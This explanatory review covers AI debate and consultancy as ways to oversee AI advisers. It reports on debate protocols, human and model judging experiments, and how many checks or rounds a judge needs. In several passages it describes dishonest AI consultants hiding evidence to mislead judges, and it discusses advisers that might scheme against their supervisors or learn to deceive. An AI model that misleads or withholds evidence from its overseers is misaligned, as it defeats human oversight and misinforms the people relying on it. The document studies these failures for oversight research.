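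Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may see errors in his probabilities that he can't. Irving acknowledged in reply to a reader that the protocol needs some guarantee that their knowledge is similar, which could come from making the debaters copies of one model and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning.

Another reader asked what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias, such as rating gloomy claims as less likely. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one reaches the judge, so she could exploit the bias. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or give probabilities that contradict each other, and Alice could gain either way. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a major problem.

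The mathematical guarantee also has practical limits. The proof shows that there exists a good enough Bob who needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power. But the procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. Training would have to find him another way. The bound on his computing power also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

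The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Two of those researchers also led the work on the October 2026 protocol, in which Bob picks a sub-claim at random. Li and colleagues list two weaknesses of the prover-estimator protocol that theirs avoids. The prover-estimator guarantee against false answers holds on average across many questions, so it may fail on a particular one, and Bob's best strategy depends on the one Alice has chosen. In the newer protocol, the guarantee applies to every question, and each debater has an honest strategy that works whatever the other does. But it also covers only stable arguments, so it doesn't help with the 1,024-leaf argument either.

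### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover broke this claim into sub-claims, the estimator assigned each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. At the end, a stronger commercial model took the judge's place and decided whether the last claim was true.

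Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question in a batch. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration using the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). They updated the prover every fifth iteration through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing claims that the estimator had misjudged and for making arguments that led to correct answers.

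Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters had similar problems. The larger one took four days to run 120 iterations.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first sub-claim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. If the judge rules on an irrelevant claim, neither model learns much from the result about how to argue better.

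Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable through this type of training, and they say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their experiment only weakly supports the claim about scale. The prover was updated once every five iterations, or at most about 20 times in 100 iterations, so it's not surprising that it barely changed. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they had no measure of obfuscation. The models failed to learn the basic game, so the experiment couldn't show whether the protocol would stop a capable prover from hiding a flaw.

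They recommend checking that the judge's rulings are reliable, training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and only then testing the debaters on arguments with hidden flaws. Such arguments are hard to build. One proposal in the discussion of the 2025 post was to show the debaters a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and ask whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could replace the textbook's proof with a different one that is correct in every step.

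## Single advisers and judges who stop too early

A claim can also go unanswered because nobody is there to reply, as in a consultancy, or because the judge ends the debate before a reply. Michael and colleagues measured both problems in their 2023 study with human judges, debaters and consultants.

### The hidden-story experiment

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters and consultants had the full stories, which averaged 27,700 characters. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, which software checked against the story. A consultant could write up to 1,500, including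 up to 500 of quotes. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they continued. A perfect score is 0. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Giving the correct answer 90% earns −0.15 and giving it 10% earns −3.32, so confident mistakes are expensive.

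| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies and needed fewer rounds. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average if they had said 50% at the start and stopped there. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this, since four rounds lowered the score by at most 0.2 points. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

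The results for GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, showed no clear difference between the formats. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

The human comparison also has a weakness, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants had changed by then. The gap between human debate and consultancy only just remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences between judges.

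### Causes of the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues then labelled every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer. These are the labels that bear most on missing replies and missing evidence:

| What went wrong | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
| The honest side didn't use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
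| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The debaters didn't respond to each other | 0% | 21% |
| The judge stopped right after changing their mind | 4% | 8% |

The main problem in consultancy was that nobody else could supply what the consultant left out. The problems in debate were more varied, and another round would not have fixed all of them. For example, it would not have helped a judge who missed a clear reply that was already in the transcript.

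One session could receive several labels. For example, a judge might have stopped after one round in a debate where the honest debater also left important evidence unused. Including labels not shown here, the percentages for debates add up to 242%, or about 2.4 labels per wrong verdict. Fixing one cause might therefore leave another in place, and adding the percentages doesn't show how many errors came from missing replies. The study does report a combined figure for the two kinds of early stopping, which is 33% of the wrong debates.

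The percentages are consistent with totals of 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies. If those totals are right, six judges (25%) stopped after one round, two (8%) stopped after changing their minds, and five debates (21%) lacked proper replies. Six out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of stopping after one round between about 12% and 45%. The labels also cover only wrong verdicts. If a quarter of the correct debates also ended after one round, stopping then would not have made an error more likely.

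### A compulsory further round

In these debates, both debaters gave their opening statements simultaneously, so neither had replied to anything after one round, and a judge who stopped there had in effect heard two consultants.

One such debate was about Robert, a superhuman who kills Peter, one of the scientists who created him. The judge had to decide whether Robert felt emotional about the killing or had become completely logical. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic who didn't understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer and ended the debate, remarking that "there is likely to be no follow up". But the honest debater still had a good reply. Robert made his statement about logic to Peter, so he must have made it before the killing, and the tear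 came afterwards.

The scoring rule gave the judge little reason to stop. Moving from 30% to 90% on the correct answer would have gained 1.59 points, enough to offset the penalty for more than thirty further rounds. Michael and colleagues suspected that they had failed to account for the time and effort of judging another round. Letting the debaters decide when to finish had worked no better in their pilot sessions, because honest debaters overestimated how strong their arguments were and ended too early.

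They proposed making judges wait at least one extra round after the first, and again whenever the judges changed their preferred answer. Another option was to reward accuracy more heavily. They tested neither. At best, the extra round would have corrected all eight debates that ended too early, raising accuracy from 84% to about 90%. The same calculation for consultancy gives a rise from 74% to 77%. Both figures assume that the extra round never turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

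Each compulsory round can add as many as 1,500 characters of argument, even to debates that the judge had already decided correctly. The rule also needs a cap, because a judge who keeps changing their mind would keep triggering it, and at the cap the judge could again stop immediately after a change of mind. If a false claim in the last speech of an extra round strengthens the judge's existing view, the rule doesn't give anyone a chance to answer it.

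Unlike fixing the number of rounds in advance, the proposal still leaves debaters unsure whether a speech is the last, so they have some reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute. The extra time also goes to the debates where a reply is most likely to be missing.

### Questions in place of an opponent

In consultancy, a judge who hasn't read the story has to do some of an opponent's work by asking questions. Michael and colleagues collected judges' and consultants' tactics from feedback sessions. Judges found it useful to ask for the text around a quote, for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned, and for a rebuttal to the judge's own account of how the rival answer might be true. Dishonest consultants learned to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to appear cooperative while giving the judge little useful information.

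One question, asked in two formats, shows what this can miss. In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. In the debate, the honest debater quoted a passage about a stolen car where Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

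In the consultancy, the consultant argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant mentioned that Pashkov pocketed the invoice but never said what he did with it. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant said that the Cubans were later arrested but not that Pashkov had framed them. The judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500, and neither passage helped. After eleven speeches, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and wrote that the consultant might be hiding evidence, which was true, but the judge didn't know which passage to ask for.

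Asking at random is slow. A consultant could quote at most 500 characters in one turn, and a story of 27,700 characters contains about 55 blocks of that length. If only one block contains the decisive passage, the judge would have to read 53 of them to have about a 95% chance of finding it.

Careful questioning sometimes works. In another consultancy, the judge had to decide the main benefit of becoming a changeling, a person whose body has been altered to suit another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The software numbered each quote's position in the story, so the judge could ask for the text between two quotes. The consultant supplied most of one gap but omitted the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge noticed from the position numbers that some text was still missing,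 asked again, and eventually gave the correct answer a 90% probability. This took nine speeches, and Michael and colleagues describe such successes as unusual.

Unlike a saved copy in cross-examination, a consultant remembers every earlier question and can keep their answers consistent with what they have already hidden.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often questioning exposes an AI adviser's mistakes. The study asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to a language model that had answered three of their four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. On the question the model had got wrong, 72 participants still chose the right answer. The model simply gave 20 of them the right answer during the conversation, while 40 drew out a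 contradiction, pieced the answer together by asking several questions, or both. Questioning therefore corrected the model's mistake in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

### Contested claims over three rounds

A single adviser can mislead judges even when the judges can't stop early. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They gave an initial verdict, went through three complete rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, and gave a final verdict. A copy working alone, called the consultant, was randomly assigned to defend the true or the false position.

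In 448 debate sessions, the share of correct verdicts rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancy sessions it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small fall hides two large movements, which appear when the sessions are divided by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

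Judges heard a single consultant, with no opponent, over three rounds and could ask questions. They still moved towards the consultant's position by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the correct verdict and the consultant argued against it. The judge kept that verdict in only about half of them.

Judges were also badly overconfident after consultancy. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

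The advantage of debate came mostly from judges with mainstream views, who did 15 percentage points better after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been due to chance. In the human study, Rahman and colleagues used a single model and tested only claims about COVID-19, so the size of the effect on human judges may differ for other topics or stronger advisers.

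### How many checks are enough

A judge who questions a single adviser needs a way to decide when to stop. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats the conversation as a series of checks and calculates how many a claim must pass. An answer doesn't pass a check just by sounding convincing.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI model says has no conflicts. Suppose this means that 100 requirements hold, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Let f be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and h the chance that the organiser does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

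1 − h(1 − f).

If the schedule contains one conflict, f is 0.99. With h = 0.9, the bound is 0.991. The organiser multiplies the bounds from all the rounds and accepts the schedule once the product is no higher than the error rate they will tolerate. For an error rate of 5%, this takes 332 passed checks. An organiser with time for only 20 would stop much too early, since a schedule with one conflict could pass all of them 83% of the time.

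More rounds also give a true claim more chances to fail, because in any round the model may give an inadequate answer or the person may make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a stronger check that a false claim passes only 20% of the time. They assume that the model always answers adequately and that the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round.

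| Rounds | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Highest chance of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 11 | Below 0.001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | Below 0.001% | 22.0% |

If the judge will tolerate a 10% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, the review should last between two and eleven rounds. These reliability figures are assumptions, and nobody has yet measured them in people.

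The method requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the adviser does. The judges of the hidden stories had no such checks. When they asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant could choose a harmless passage. Questions that only clarify the adviser's meaning use up a round without adding evidence. The adviser's answers can also steer the judge towards parts of the claim where nothing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed share of the checks for random selection. If only half the rounds use a random check and the other questions catch nothing, the organiser needs about twice as many rounds.

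When the rounds run out, the protocol rejects the claim. The claim may still be true, because rejection means only that it hasn't met the standard for acceptance. The protocol would reject the schedule after 20 rounds even if every check had gone well.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questions another and can accept its answer at any time, without following the rule for counting checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 74% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. A judge who can't check the answers may therefore gain nothing from asking questions,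 and a more capable judge may still accept many wrong answers.

### The objection to assigned falsehoods

Most of the evidence against single advisers comes from consultants who had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes them does no better than chance. Real AI systems may be right much more often, so critics argue that this form of consultancy is an unfairly weak baseline that makes debate look better than it is.

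Rahman and colleagues found that judges were correct 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in 79% of sessions, compared with 70% after debate. They would match debate with a consultant that was right slightly more than 70% of the time. But a judge who always accepted the 90% consultant's answer would be correct 90% of the time, so on average the judges' scrutiny would make their verdicts worse.

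In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned the model reached 71% accuracy, while accepting its original answers would have given 75%.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues for letting the AI choose which answer to defend, even if it might be scheming against its supervisors, provided developers train it to produce the most convincing answer and justification it can. If true answers are usually easier to defend convincingly, such a system has a reason to choose them whatever its other aims. The argument relies on much the same hope as debate, that truth has an advantage in persuading the judge.

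Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of consultancy in 2024, without that training. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate if it had chosen the answer itself. One likely reason is that the wrong answers a model chooses tend to look right. Judges caught these errors much more often when a second model argued against the chosen answer. Open consultancy is therefore a fairer test of average accuracy, but the adviser's mistakes can still go unchallenged.

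Experiments that assign advisers false answers to defend can also make consultancy look safer than it is. In the hidden-story experiment, GPT-4 lied poorly, which helped judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuade judges more effectively when they defend positions they already favour. An adviser that has made an honest mistake, or has learned to deceive, may be harder to catch than one told to defend the wrong side.

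Researchers still have a good reason to assign the answers. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, 100 sessions contain only about five errors, which is too few to show how judges handle them. Assigning the wrong answer half the time gives researchers fifty. The judges' accuracy is then useful as a stress test, but it isn't an estimate of how well people would do with an ordinary AI adviser.

A debate gives the judge a case for each answer and lets each side attack the other's case in its replies. Neither kind of consultancy shows how much the replies contribute. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) isolates their effect with double consultancy, in which one adviser argues for each answer and neither sees the other's claims. Any advantage debate has over this format should come from the replies.

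Recchia and colleagues showed half of their participants an argument for each answer before the participants questioned the model. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's original answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were clearly more accurate. Some of the protection that debate offers may therefore come from hearing a case for the other answer, even if neither argument gets a reply.

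## Judge accuracy with more or fewer rounds

Extra rounds should improve judges' accuracy a lot if judges depend on replies, but only a little if they benefit mainly from hearing a case for each answer. Researchers have tested this mostly with debaters who weren't trained to win, at first people and later ordinary language models. In most of these experiments, accuracy stopped rising after a few rounds at most, though not always for the same reason.

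### One and two turns with human judges

The earliest test, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), had no replies. Fourteen hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotes. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the arguments, the quotes and the story, so they could search the story but not read it.

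About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had rated the most tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments, so adding the arguments didn't help. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed partly because the writers had worked independently and so hadn't rebutted each other.

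For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid ten writers to write counter-arguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They gave one verdict after reading the arguments and another after reading the counter-arguments, and they could abstain.

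The counter-arguments had no significant effect on judges' accuracy. The share of correct verdicts went from 72.8% before judges read them to 72.2% after. When the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, it rose from 60.6% to 64.7%. Judges who saw only quotes and no arguments also improved, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so a second look at the question may explain most of the gain.

The judges' access to the story is a more likely explanation than bad writing. These judges could look for the answer themselves, whereas judges in the later hidden-story experiments knew only what the debaters told them. Bad writing is unlikely because the researchers graded a sample of the arguments, and the average was more than 7 out of 10.

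### Up to six rounds with model judges

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions about stories the judges could not read. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 drafts of each speech and used the one that another model call rated most persuasive. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

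Both debaters spoke at the same time, so a one-round debate contained no replies. Letting the debaters answer each other therefore improved model judges' accuracy little or not at all, compared with two opening speeches alone.

Khan and colleagues thought that the debater with the wrong answer might become more persuasive in later rounds. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated the draft speeches, it gave lower ratings in later rounds to speeches for the wrong answer and higher ratings to those for the right one. The two may be compatible, because the judge that clearly got worse was the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

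In consultancy, judges became more accurate with more rounds. The consultant became less persuasive over time whether its answer was right or wrong, but more so when it was wrong. Khan and colleagues attributed this decline to the judge's questions, which may have made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

They used three rounds in their main experiments, even though model judges didn't need that many. Three was the smallest number that let a debater criticise the opponent in the second round and defend against criticism in the third. They didn't vary the number of rounds for human judges, but 16 of the judges answered a questionnaire. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. People may therefore use later rounds in ways the 2023 models didn't, though wanting more rounds doesn't mean they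 would judge more accurately with them.

Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in 2024. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The judge saw everything the debaters saw in six of the sets, but lacked their source text in the other three. Changing the number of turns had little effect on the results.

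Experiments with related methods show a similar pattern, though scores stop improving after different numbers of rounds. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated whether another model's output was unsafe. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the reference labels beyond what chance would produce, was 0.571 without debate, 0.696 after one round, 0.733 after three and 0.722 after five. The first round produced about three-quarters of the gain seen after three rounds.

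In other studies, models discuss a question among themselves and produce an answer without a separate judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models answering 50 hard science questions made most of their gains by the fourth round. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models did best after one round, with 79.7% accuracy, and one sometimes got stuck in a loop in longer discussions. These results are weaker evidence about judged debates, because the models can change their own answers and have no opponent to defeat.

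### The critic's first statement

Elasky and colleagues tested the value of later speeches most directly. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters. It saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so its difficulty was checking the answer, not getting the evidence.

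They compared what the judge decided after seeing three amounts of material:

- the proposer's answer alone
- the answer and the critic's first statement, in which it agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons (openings-only debate)
- both of these and the two rounds of simultaneous speeches that follow (full debate)

The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising incorrect answers. Plain accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who approves everything. On the puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

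The scores below are from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that they updated in June.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Answer alone | With critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
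| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

For the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen pairings, the critic's first statement raised the score by 14 to 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. The two further rounds changed it by little more than one point in either direction. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairings showed no significant gain from the critic, with or without the later rounds.

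Elasky and colleagues explain the split by comparing the critic with the judge. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it could add little. Those two judges also did less checking of their own when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only in 16% to 31% with one. Another language model labelled this behaviour and no human checked its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large.

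The critic reads the proposer's answer before writing its first statement, so that statement is already a reply. In openings-only debate, the proposer never gets to answer the critic's objections, but judges lost almost no accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' one-round debates, by contrast, neither side had seen the other's case.

The critics' mistakes may explain why a defence from the proposer mattered so little. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic objected to a correct answer in only 0.8% to 3.5% of debates, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut. The critic more often approved a wrong answer, in 7.2% to 20.2% of debates. Neither side could change its position once the debate had started, so in these cases both kept supporting the same wrong answer, and two more rounds gave the judge no opposing argument. Later speeches could help more in a subject where critics often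 raise convincing but false objections.

### Verdicts that the later speeches changed

An average can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared the judge's verdict on each problem with and without the later speeches. The last two columns below are calculated from their reported changes in error rate.

| Proposer and critic | Problems | Verdicts changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
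|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

Across all five pairings, 239 of 3,185 verdicts changed, with 123 becoming right and 116 becoming wrong. The later speeches may not have caused all of these changes, because a model can reach different verdicts on two readings of the same transcript.

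The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict most often. In 104 of its 132 changes, it went from rejecting the answer to approving it. More argument led this judge to approve more answers but did not improve its accuracy.

In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic raised a correct objection in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's program doubled a number until it was large enough and then printed four times the result. The critic said the program failed on an input of 0, for which the right output was 1. (The critic thought the program would print 0, when it would print 4, but either output is wrong.) The judge dismissed the objection with a table that falsely claimed the code handled 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

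Longer debates could also lead a judge to overrule two debaters who were both right. In some of the Qwen3.5-122B debates, the proposer and the critic agreed on a correct solution, which the judge accepted after the openings but rejected after the full debate. The judge tended to make up its own counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes. Elasky and colleagues suspected this happened because their instructions told the judge to be sceptical and to check the solution independently.

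They repeated the judging of these programming debates with simpler instructions and with a larger judge. The full debate did no better than the openings in any combination:

| Judge and instructions | Answer alone | With critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
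| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The larger judge did much better with the answer alone, so the critic's contribution fell from 18.5 points to about five. Some of debate's apparent advantage in the original experiment came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at assessing an answer without a critic.

The June update added mathematics problems, and the result was much the same. The later speeches changed the score from 0.709 to 0.690 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.625 to 0.575 for the smaller Qwen pairing, and from 0.727 to 0.746 for gpt-oss.

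A consultant's extra speeches did more harm in mathematics. The same three judges scored 0.641, 0.750 and 0.625 when they saw only the answer, and 0.535, 0.682 and 0.541 after the consultant had defended it unopposed. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the speeches led the less capable judges to agree with wrong answers. Khan and colleagues had found that longer consultancies helped, but their judges could ask questions and had no other way to learn about the story. The mathematics judges could see the whole problem and asked no questions.

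Later speeches also cost money. On the programming problems, a full debate between the larger Qwen models cost about 5.9 cents and an openings-only debate 2.1 cents. For Claude on the logic puzzles, a full debate cost $1.55 and an openings-only debate 76 cents. Elasky and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs a single verdict per task could ask for an answer, get one independent critique, and stop there.

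That advice has limits. The logic results come from 120 puzzles, so one changed verdict shifts accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and the results could hide a small benefit from rebuttals. The experiment also measured only verdicts. In training, speeches that don't change a verdict might still affect what the debaters learn. One commenter on the post objected that a critic who may agree isn't really an adversary, and that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". A critic with a reason to win even when the proposer is right might raise more false objections, which would give the proposer more to rebut.

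It is also unclear whether the judges checked the critic's statement or simply accepted it. In the preprint, Elasky and colleagues credit the successful judges with checking the critic's claims, but in the June post they write that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" them. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so this gap doesn't prove that the judge deferred to the critic. But a judge that mostly follows the critic would gain little from speeches made after the critic has taken a side.

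### Three rounds and what the judge believed before

Carro and colleagues measured what people and models believed before and after debates with a fixed length of three rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and wrote up to 100 words per turn. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The judges couldn't consult a source, but the design didn't hide evidence from them.

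The study had 507 human participants in five groups. Before reading anything, about half held a correct general belief about the subject and half a wrong one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew is also likely to incorrectly answer a more specific question about American policy towards them.

Judges who read a debate about their question improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, a significant gain. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance. Two other groups also read debates, then discussed the question with other judges. Before the discussion, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose in all three debate groups, but the gains ranged from 4 to 16 points, so the size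 of the effect is uncertain.

Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than confident ones. This fits the idea that firm beliefs are harder to shift, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

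Carro and colleagues then gave the models a general belief through their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed after the debate, going from 52.3% to 50.8%. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong, so the debate moved the model slightly further in the direction it already leaned. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a wrong belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Since these beliefs are artificial, a model may keep one because it is following its instructions, not because the arguments failed to persuade it.

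Every debate had three rounds, so the before-and-after figures can't show whether one round would have done as well or whether a fourth would have helped. They do suggest that when extra rounds leave average accuracy unchanged, the rounds may still have affected judges, helping those who started out right and hurting those who started out wrong.

### What else changes when a debate gets longer

An extra round gives the debaters a chance to reply, but it also changes other things that affect the verdict.

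A later round can also add new evidence. In the hidden-story experiments, a later speech may contain a decisive quote unrelated to the opponent's last claim. Khan and colleagues found that judges were much more accurate when they saw only quotes than when they saw both quotes and arguments. A gain from a second round could therefore come from the additional quotes. New evidence matters less on programming problems, since the judge has the problem and the code from the start.

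More rounds also mean more words. At Khan and colleagues' usual limit of 150 words per speech, a one-round debate has up to 300 words and a six-round debate up to 1,800. Length can sway people as well as models. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, whether or not that answer was right. More reassuringly, in Khan and colleagues' trials with people, accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across a group of debates that included some with arguments of 80 to 110 words and some with arguments of 300 to 350 words.

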